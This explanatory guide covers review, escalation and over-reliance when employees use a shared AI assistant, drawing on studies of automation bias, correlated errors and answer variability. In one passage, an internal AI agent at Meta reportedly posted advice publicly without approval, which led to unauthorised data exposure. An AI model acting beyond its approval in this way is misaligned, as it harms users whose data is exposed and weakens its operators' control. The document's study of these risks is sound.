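# Human review and escalation when staff rely on a shared AI assistant

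## How a shared AI assistant works and what can go wrong

A shared AI assistant is one AI system that an organisation provides to many employees for questions, drafts or advice. Most run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to what a person types. The employer connects the model to internal documents such as staff policies and procedure manuals, and employees ask it questions they would once have asked a colleague or a helpdesk.

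Some of the assistant's answers are wrong, and organisations use review and escalation to deal with them. In a review, a person examines an AI answer before anyone uses it and can change or reject it. Escalation means passing a question or an answer to someone with more expertise or authority. Without it, reviewers have to guess at the hard cases. For example, a payroll officer reviews a drafted letter by reading it and striking out a wrong figure. If the officer cannot tell whether a figure is right, they escalate it to the pensions team.

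### One question, from start to finish

The UK government's Ask Ops chatbot is a small, well-documented example. The Central Digital and Data Office, in *DSIT: Ask Ops Chatbot* (2024), described a prototype that would answer questions about HR guidance for 265 staff. *Providing government employees with AI-powered HR guidance and support*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the tool as being in early testing with the same number of people. Suppose one of them asks how much leave they get after seven years' service with a six-month career break, a question much like one of the office's own examples.

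The software sends the question to the model together with instructions that the employer wrote in advance. The Ask Ops developers used these instructions to give the model the role of an operations specialist and to set the format of its replies. They also specified what the model should do when guidance conflicts, when documents date from different years, and when the office's own policy overrides that of the wider Cabinet Office. If the documents don't contain an answer, the model should reply that it found none. A reply in which the assistant declines to answer is called an abstention, whether or not it names a person to ask. Employees do not normally see the instructions, even though an instruction about which policy prevails can determine how much leave someone takes.

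The assistant then searches documents for material on which to base its answer, a step called retrieval. The developers cut 1,101 intranet files into passages and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. This can bring up outdated material, because last year's leave policy may resemble the question as closely as this year's. The developers also left the function for reading images and tables switched off because it slowed replies and raised costs, so the search could miss a leave entitlement that appears only in a table.

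The model then summarizes the passages. In Ask Ops, that model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The Ask Ops developers gave it a separate calculation tool because they considered language models weak at mathematical reasoning. A list of sources appears under the answer.

As the last step, the office expects the employee to open the cited guidance and confirm that it answers the question. The office names no other reviewer. It planned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and possibly a form for reporting urgent problems to the development team. Neither goes directly to a content owner, the person responsible for the rule or document behind an answer. A developer can find out why the chatbot retrieved the wrong page but has no authority to settle what the leave rule is.

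The employee's own check is therefore the only review in Ask Ops, and it is only as good as the citations. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at the financial data company Bloomberg, in which 55 employees asked an assistant of the same general design about 4,000 questions. Some answers included plausible links that matched none of the retrieved documents. Others cited a real document that did not contain the claim, or a suitable one that was too long for the reader to find the passage easily. The team then tested about 500 questions from the pilot on two openly available models, both well behind today's best. Under ordinary prompting, between 18% and 54% of answers included at least one link from outside the retrieved documents, depending on the model and the prompt.

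Kabra and colleagues brought that figure to zero with an extra software step. It keeps an extracted passage whole only if more than 70% of its five-word sequences also occur in the cited document; otherwise it trims the passage, reassigns it to the right document or drops it. This step checks that the words exist in the source but not that the source is still in force, so an accurate quotation from a withdrawn policy would pass.

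In March 2026 Amazon stated that one of its recent website incidents involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributed the incident to user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. How much AI contributed to Amazon's other outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays press reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference was later removed.

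### What changes when everyone asks the same assistant

Colleagues make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide than a shared assistant's. Suppose 100 employees each need the same rule, and any source they consult is wrong 5% of the time. If each asks a different colleague, and the colleagues err independently, about five employees get a wrong answer. The chance that any given three of those colleagues are all wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all 100 employees instead ask one assistant that draws on the same page each time and gives them all the same answer, they are all right or all wrong together, so the chance that any given three get a wrong answer is 1 in 20.

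The average number of wrong answers is five in both cases, but the errors cluster differently, which affects how likely people are to discover them. If five people misunderstand the rule, they will sooner or later meet someone who knows better. If a hundred people have the same wrong answer, comparing answers won't reveal the mistake because they will all agree.

Real colleagues fall somewhere between these extremes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures how often human errors coincide in three large datasets, in which people labelled images, judged the emotion in video clips or forecast events. Three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent for the images, and 2.7 times as often for both the clips and the forecasts. Among the forecasters, three members of one team, who could see each other's forecasts, were all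 wrong 1.21 times as often as three people from different teams. Forecasters who had only their training in common shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so this is only an association, but it fits the case of an office, where staff who all rely on one helpdesk or one intranet page are already less independent than they look. A shared assistant extends that single channel to the whole workforce.

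Asking a second assistant doesn't provide a very independent check either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from three companies 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models are now old, and forecasting is a different task from looking up a policy, so the exact number will not apply to policy questions put to current assistants.

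Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed into the forecasts of people on the prediction platform Metaculus, and found none. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and had little reason to defer to the models. A shared error does harm only when people accept it, and how often they do varies widely with the task and the person.

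Researchers disagree about how much the sharing itself matters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed that a common scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Raghavan's later paper with Hedden, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), concludes that some common objections to a single algorithm fail and that the rest are not decisive in general. It concerns decisions about people, in fields such as hiring and lending. Within one organisation, an advantage of sharing is that correcting one page can fix the answer for everyone who asks afterwards, whereas colleagues who misremember something must each be corrected. The correction does not help people who have already acted on the wrong answer.

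An answer can also reach people who did not ask for it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its reply publicly without approval. Another employee acted on the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta's spokesperson said that a human could have given the same bad advice, and that further checks by the engineer who acted on it would have prevented the incident. Both points are fair, but the second makes the person who acts on an answer responsible for all of the review.

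A shared assistant can also cause the opposite problem by giving colleagues different answers to the same question. The design of HERMeS, the UK finance ministry's assistant, makes this possible. HM Treasury's *HMT: HERMeS* (2025) explains that each team has its own login, tied to its own folders, and that no account can draw on another account's documents. Even when everyone searches the same files, answers can differ because of differences in wording, chance variation in the model's output, or updates.

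When two employees compare notes and find that the assistant gave them different answers, they have a reason to ask someone. Each answer may still turn out to be right for the person who asked, for example because one of them works part-time. Matching answers give employees no reason to check, but both may rest on the same faulty page, so staff may trust them more than they should.

### Automation bias

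Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The problem predates chatbots, and research on it began in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in "glass cockpits", where computers calculate routes and diagnose faults. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and divided those errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong automated advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

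*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, tested whether automation causes people to miss problems or whether people are just inattentive. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no alert at six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

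The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But it also led to mistakes that rarely happened without it, and an average accuracy score would have hidden them.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omissions unchanged. Because the participants were students at a simulator, the rates are weak evidence about office staff. Checking is probably harder in an office, though, because the students could glance at a gauge they knew to be right, while an employee has to open a document, find the passage and judge whether it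 still applies.

By Amazon's account, its engineer made an error of commission. An error of omission in an office might begin when an employee asks the assistant which approvals a contract needs. The assistant lists three but leaves out a fourth, so nobody seeks it. A reviewer who reads only the answer will struggle to catch the omission, because everything it does say is correct.

Over-reliance is accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but haste or having no way to check the answer can also cause it. Under-reliance can lead an employee to act on a faulty memory instead of a correct answer, or to send the HR team a question that needed no human attention. A warning that makes staff distrust everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so an organisation has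 to count them separately.

### Alderway, an invented organisation

Published figures seldom show how many wrong answers staff use. *Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, 2026) reports that an assistant open to all staff at the UK Department for Business and Trade answered 61% of queries immediately. That figure measures coverage and doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

Alderway is an invented organisation, used as an example for the arithmetic. Its starting figures are assumptions, chosen because they are round, and a real organisation would replace them with its own measurements. "Materially wrong" means wrong enough to change what someone does or decides. "Unaided" means before Alderway has set up any formal review.

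| Alderway, per week | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that staff use | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Share materially wrong | 5% | Assumption |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 10,000 × 0.05 |
| Wrong answers that staff notice unaided | 200 | Assumption |
| Wrong answers that remain in use | 300 | 500 − 200 |

Staff therefore notice 40% of the errors, and the number left in use is the volume multiplied by the error rate and the share that staff miss: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 300. Alderway could halve that to 150 by cutting the error rate to 2.5%, which is mostly a job for developers and content owners, or by raising the share of errors that people catch from 40% to 70%, which is a job for review. The table leaves out under-reliance, where staff reject correct answers.

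The total of 300 also doesn't show whether the errors share a source. They could be 300 unrelated slips, each in a different piece of work, or they could all come from one outdated paragraph that 300 people relied on. In the second case, Alderway has a single page to correct and 300 pieces of work to trace.

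## How often staff act on wrong answers

Alderway's staff receive 500 wrong answers each week. They notice 200 and use the other 300, or 60%. That rate is an assumption, and a real organisation has to estimate its own. In experiments with chatbots, people accepted anywhere from about 20% to more than 90% of wrong answers. Much of the difference depends on how sure people were of their own answer beforehand, and on whether anyone told them when the assistant had been wrong.

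### Three measures of reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers commonly measure overreliance. Most of the measures come from older research on how people take advice from one another, in which a person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final one.

The simplest measure is acceptance of wrong advice, the share of wrong outputs that people adopt. Suppose Alderway's assistant tells 40 employees that a purchase needs one approval when it needs two, and 28 give "one" as their final answer. The acceptance rate is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. But if ten of those 28 already believed one approval was enough, the advice didn't change their answers.

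The switch fraction leaves out those ten because it measures how often people change an initial answer to match the AI's. Of the 30 employees whose initial answer differed from the assistant's, 18 changed to match it, so the switch fraction is 60%. This is a better guide to how many errors the assistant causes, but acceptance is a better guide to how many end up in Alderway's work, since the ten who were wrong from the start will also skip the second approval.

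Weight of advice is for numerical answers. It is the distance a person moved towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

(final answer − initial answer) ÷ (assistant's answer − initial answer)

If an employee guesses that a colleague is due 20 days' leave, sees the assistant's figure of 30 and settles on 26, the weight of advice is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the employee ignored the assistant, and 1 means they adopted its figure. If the correct entitlement was 22 days, the advice increased the employee's error from two days to four.

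An employer has to calculate these measures separately for correct and wrong answers. With Alderway's mix of 95% correct and 5% wrong answers, a team that accepts 90% of both kinds has an overall acceptance rate of 90%. A team that accepts 93% of the correct answers and only 33% of the wrong ones has the same overall rate but accepts far fewer errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it is harder to count how often people act on wrong answers from a chatbot, because a conversation has no single moment of decision and an answer can be partly right. A reply about parental leave might give the correct length of leave but the wrong notice period. They suggest scoring the parts of an answer separately, measuring how much of a draft the user changes, and logging whether users open the sources. A user may leave a draft unchanged because it was correct, so an unchanged draft doesn't prove over-reliance.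 For a policy assistant, the practical approach is to decide in advance which detail would change what the employee does, such as a deadline or the name of an approver, and record whether that detail appears in the finished work.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Much of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can mark a diagnosis against an agreed answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

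Half the physicians could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Everyone could also use conventional references, and consulting the chatbot was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

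| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures come from the preprint. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and even the smallest difference in each range is a substantial loss.

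The averages also understate the effect of bad advice, because three of the second group's six cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group would have got the leading diagnosis right about 62% of the time on the others, against 90.5% for the first group. That would be roughly 29 more wrong diagnoses per 100 when the advice was bad, even though all the doctors had training and many did not open the chatbot.

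That gap is still not an acceptance rate. Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the missing benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a no-AI baseline. Correct AI support greatly improved participants' decisions, and incorrect support lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

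Experienced staff are less likely to act on wrong answers, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

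*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Both conditions are common among users of a shared assistant. For example, a warehouse manager who asks about sick pay is not a specialist in it, and has to find and interpret a policy to check the answer.

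### The effect of confidence and feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested these conditions more directly in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

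In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants, always wrong for others, and, in the first two experiments, right half the time for a third group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer, so the switch fraction is the share of participants who ended up agreeing with it.

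| Average initial confidence on the last question | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, if the assistant had been right four times | Switched, if it had been right twice | Switched, if it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the last two rows, every participant started with the correct answer and the assistant argued for the wrong one, so every switch was an error. In the first two rows, the assistant was wrong for only about half the participants, but they switched about as often whether it was right or wrong. Among those who received feedback, 82% switched when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference small enough to be chance. People who are unsure also change their answers fairly often without any advice. Jones and colleagues put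 the rate of switching without advice at about 40% for the first experiment and about 3% for the confident participants in the third.

Participants who received feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation, relied less on an assistant that kept getting things wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's track record had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could also be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad assistant.

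The second row is the most familiar situation in an office. Employees usually ask because they don't know the rule, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right. Alderway's staff miss 300 errors each week, so those errors give them no reason to trust the assistant less. But the 89% in that row is probably too high for everyday work, because employers don't normally instruct an assistant to defend a falsehood as persuasively as it can, and the students in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong.

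Much of the persuasion came from the assistant's explanation. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the assistant switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving its answer without reasoning. A wrong rule with a fluent justification is likely to mislead more people than the same rule in a list of search results. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate to begin with, but they were no less likely to be persuaded to change their answer.

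The fourth experiment compared a newer model with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. They already followed the model about 83% of the time in their first conversation, before it had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they see evidence of error. An employer that launches a new assistant therefore shouldn't expect staff to check it carefully for the first few weeks and relax later.

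### Assistants with an employer's backing

Staff may treat an assistant differently when their employer has chosen it and put its own name on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a literature review of the evidence on such systems, including customer-service chatbots, medical assistants and employers' knowledge tools. It found that direct studies in real settings are rare. Most of the available evidence comes from related tasks such as web search, quizzes and simulated advice, and the review gives no acceptance rate that an employer could use.

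Blanchard and colleagues usefully separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also distinguish attempted verification from successful verification. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer about overtime, and an employee doubts it, checks it against last year's policy by mistake and then acts on it. The employee was sceptical and tried to verify the answer, but still relied on it. Withdrawing the old policy would have helped more than a reminder to check, which would have made no difference because the employee had already checked.

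Published studies seldom record whether people doubt or check an AI's answer before relying on it. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers often change something that should make people more sceptical, see that reliance falls, and infer the steps in between. In one exception, Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a language model whose replies contained plausible misinformation and logged what they did. The most reliant people often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly. Some hesitated over the misinformation but still accepted it. An employer's software could log several of the same behaviours.

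Another study in the review shows the risk of judging an arrangement by the assistant's own test scores. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The models, working alone, identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models identified them in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask users better questions. But the gap arose in the conversation between person and model, so a more accurate model may not close it.

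Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's branding might make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an answer, but researchers have barely studied the question. Branding seems likely to matter, because an employee who sees the company logo may reasonably assume that someone has already checked the answers. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

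### What staff report about checking

Workplace surveys reach the right people but rely on employees' own accounts of what they do, and the results vary widely with the question. TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* covers a survey of 2,000 UK workers in which 24% say they verify an AI answer before acting on it. IT Brief UK reports that 37% of UK technology workers say they *always* verify. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that 99% of 1,000 business decision-makers surveyed say they spend at least some time each week checking AI outputs. All three figures could be true of the same workforce, because someone who checks one answer in ten spends some time checking but doesn't always verify.

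The first survey also found that 39% of workers had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. This is the share of workers who had done so at least once, not the share of wrong answers they accepted. Suppose an Alderway employee uses 500 answers a year, of which 5%, or 25, are wrong. Even a careful employee with only a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer has a 93% chance of accepting at least one during the year (1 − 0.9²⁵). The survey figure can therefore be high even when workers are careful. Workers can also report only the mistakes they found out about, so the figure can be low if careless workers don't notice theirs.

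Many of these surveys also come from companies with something to sell. Censuswide ran the survey of 2,000 workers for O'Reilly, a learning company, and an O'Reilly executive told TechRadar that the answer was more training. La Fosse (2026), a recruitment and training company, surveyed over 2,000 UK technology workers and found that two-thirds had seen AI cause a mistake at their company. The figures in IT Brief UK appear to come from the same survey. Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company information, surveyed 1,500 UK digital workers. In its *The UK's AI policies are stronger than its verification habits*, 70% of UK AI users admit to passing on work that they had not adequately verified, did not fully understand or could not defend. The 70% figure does not separate these three failings.

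*Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, and most employees admitted using AI results at work without checking the facts. KPMG also has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on AI, but a commercial sponsor doesn't make a figure false. Together, the surveys are decent evidence that many people leave answers unchecked, but poor evidence of how many wrong answers they accept.

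Users gave a more reassuring account when the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) evaluated its own trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the department's documents. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 staff with licences and interviewed 19. The interviewees consistently said they reviewed and edited Copilot's output before using it, and 85% of survey respondents rated the accuracy of its meeting notes as good or very good.

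Someone who attended a meeting can tell whether the notes are right. The DWP interviewees linked their confidence to knowing the material and said they were more careful with unfamiliar content. An employee who asks about an unfamiliar policy can't check the answer against memory, so an employer can infer little about policy answers from the 85%. The trial also left out frontline staff and gave licences to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated. By the time of the survey, 77% were extremely interested in keeping their licence, which gave them a reason to describe Copilot and their own habits favourably. The department's evaluators acknowledge the problems of self-selection and self-reporting.

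Software developers give similar accounts. For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 practitioners. Some described going to a language model before the documentation or a colleague, but still verifying what it produced. The researchers wanted to understand these experiences and did not try to estimate how common they are.

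People's opinions of an assistant don't reliably predict whether they will follow its advice, even when they have just seen it make mistakes. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants whose assistant had been wrong four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just taken its advice on the final question. An employer who relied on a survey of those participants would have overestimated their caution.

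### Rejecting correct answers

Even a low rate of under-reliance affects many answers, because most of the assistant's answers are correct. Alderway's assistant gives about 9,500 correct answers a week. If staff rejected 5% of them, they would discard about 475, more than twice the 200 wrong answers they notice.

Researchers call the tendency to distrust algorithms "algorithm aversion". Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This seems to conflict with the high acceptance rates above, but the two groups of studies often measure different things. Studies of aversion often test whether people choose an algorithm over their own judgement when they know it is more accurate, while studies of automation bias test what people do with a wrong output. A specialist can be too slow to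 accept good advice in general and still miss a particular mistake.

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may show under-reliance. All 50 physicians could use conventional resources, and half also had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources. Doctors with access to the model gained almost none of that advantage, perhaps because they rejected good suggestions. But they may also have asked poor questions or left out details the model needed, so the trial can't establish how much of the gap between them and the model was due to under-reliance.

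Office workers show signs of the same caution. In the survey that Onrec describes, 20% of decision-makers redo some or all of a task by hand to verify the output, and 18% ignore the output entirely. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* describes a university survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers, who were more cautious and less confident about AI than a year earlier. University of Georgia's *Using AI at work*, which appears to discuss the same survey, adds that 63% sometimes choose not to use AI tools available to them. These figures don't separate under-reliance from good judgement, such as ignoring a wrong output or not using an assistant for a task it does badly.

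### How far experiments carry over to daily work

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on AI and diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Written cases leave out much of what determines whether an employee checks an answer, such as a queue of other work or a nearby colleague who knows the rule. These omissions can make experiments overstate or understate how often staff act on wrong answers in daily work.

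People in experiments probably accept more wrong answers because their mistakes have no consequences. A student loses nothing by getting a physics question wrong, while an employee who pays a supplier the wrong amount may have to explain it. An employee may also get a second chance to notice an error when a form rejects the figure or a customer complains. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the instruction to persuade raised acceptance further.

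On the other hand, participants in experiments know they are being studied, and they often see errors frequently enough that they should be suspicious. The advice was wrong in half the cases for one group of Pakistani physicians and in 30% of the later mammograms. At Alderway, the assistant's answers are wrong 5% of the time. An employee who has received 19 good answers has little reason to check the twentieth, so staff could well accept a larger share of wrong answers in ordinary use.

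Better models change both the error rate and the rate at which staff accept wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, people find the remaining errors harder to detect because the outputs are more convincing. Suppose a new model halves Alderway's error rate to 2.5%, and acceptance of wrong answers rises from 60% to 80%. The number of wrong answers in use falls from 300 to 200 a week (10,000 × 0.025 × 0.8). A manager who counted only the model's errors would have expected it to fall to 150.

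For an assistant that answers policy questions, it is reasonable to start by assuming that staff act on 60% of wrong answers. That may be too low for staff who know little about the subject, and it is likely to be too high for people summarising their own meetings. A single figure for the whole workforce hides this difference, so an employer will learn more from a small test on its own questions than from adjusting someone else's percentage.

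### A small test for an employer

Alderway can run such a test with 40 employees and ten questions in a couple of weeks. It should choose the employees at random from the assistant's users, because volunteers may be unusually keen or careful. The questions should come from the assistant's logs, and the content owner for each one should confirm the right answer.

The test team prepares a correct reply and a wrong reply to each question in the assistant's usual style. The wrong replies should resemble mistakes the assistant makes, such as an outdated limit or a missing exception, and an employee should be able to find the mistake by opening the right document. Each employee sees three wrong replies and seven correct ones. The team rotates the wrong replies among employees so that 12 people see the wrong reply to each question and 28 see the correct one. Without this rotation, one unusually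 difficult question could distort the result.

About a week before the test, employees answer the same questions without the assistant and rate their confidence, with some unrelated questions mixed in. These answers are used as the initial answers for the switch fraction, so employees don't have to commit to an answer just before they see the assistant's reply. During the test, they should have their normal tools and a realistic time limit. The team records the final answer and whether the employee opened a source.

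Employees should know they are taking part in an exercise, but should not learn which replies were wrong until everyone has finished, because feedback changes how much people rely on the assistant. The team then has to give everyone the correct answers, or some of them will take a false rule back to work. It should report results for groups and not use them to discipline individuals, because people who expect discipline would check far more carefully than usual. The replies should also stay outside live systems. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, likewise recommends simulated cases so that an institution can see how its staff respond before real cases are at stake. An employer can also combine the test with training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes an exercise for medical students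 that began with a lecture on AI's limitations and continued with cases in a web application containing a chatbot.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Alderway's test | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies shown (40 × 3) | 120 | |
| Wrong replies accepted | 72 | 60% |
| Correct replies shown (40 × 7) | 280 | |
| Correct replies rejected | 14 | 5% |

The 120 responses to wrong replies aren't independent, because each of the 40 employees contributed three and a careful person is likely to be careful each time. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate would be about 51% to 69%. In the extreme case where each employee treated all three replies alike, there would be only 40 independent observations and the interval would be about 45% to 75%. The small number of questions adds more uncertainty, and adding questions would help more than refining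 the ten that Alderway has.

The team should also split the acceptance rate by initial confidence and by whether the employee opened a source. The second split would help show whether Alderway's staff mostly accept errors without opening a source or after opening one and misreading it, which are different problems. With 120 responses, these splits will be rough, so only a large difference should influence the design of a review.

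The test will probably underestimate acceptance in daily work, because employees know that it is an exercise and 30% of the replies are wrong. At Alderway's normal error rate, each employee would have to answer 60 questions to see three wrong replies. Once a review is running, Alderway can measure acceptance more realistically by placing known mistakes in live work. Until then, it should plan for staff to use between 225 and 375 wrong answers each week, with the upper half of that range more likely.

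## Testing how much the assistant's answers vary

Alderway's staff test uses replies that the test team wrote in advance, so it can't show how the assistant behaves. A real assistant may answer a question correctly for one employee and wrongly for the next. If the team asks each question only once, it won't learn whether another employee would get the same result. It needs to ask the same questions many times, in different words and from different accounts.

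### Why answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model is stating a notice period in days and gives "30" a probability of 80% and "28" a probability of 20%, about one employee in five will read "28". Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

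Setting the temperature to 0 should make every reply to the same request identical, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different replies when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

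The answers varied because the server's load varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny change can decide which one the model writes, which then affects the rest of the reply. An employee can therefore get a different answer to the same question depending on how many other people are using the service.

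Current models' answers vary too. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model accessed through a particular provider, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 requests to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, repeating each request five times on each of two days. In 12 of the 14 deployments, the verdict changed on at least one request. One request to Claude Opus 5.5 produced "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times on the same day.

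Lowering the temperature did little to stabilize verdicts, because eight of the deployments rejected a setting of 0 and four ignored it. Reducing the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, which an employer might do to save money, made verdicts less stable in seven of the eight deployments where Suzuki tried it.

The wording of a question affects both the search and the reply. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of one customer who asks how to close a savings account and another who asks how to shut it down. The researchers reworded questions from six public collections and compared the documents retrieved for each version. On average, the documents for two versions overlapped by only 27% to 52%, depending on the collection. When the researchers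 supplied the same documents for every wording, the answers became more alike but still differed. The researchers used small models, so the size of the effect may be different in a current assistant.

Some assistants also decide what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop, and these decisions can vary between runs even when the question is the same.

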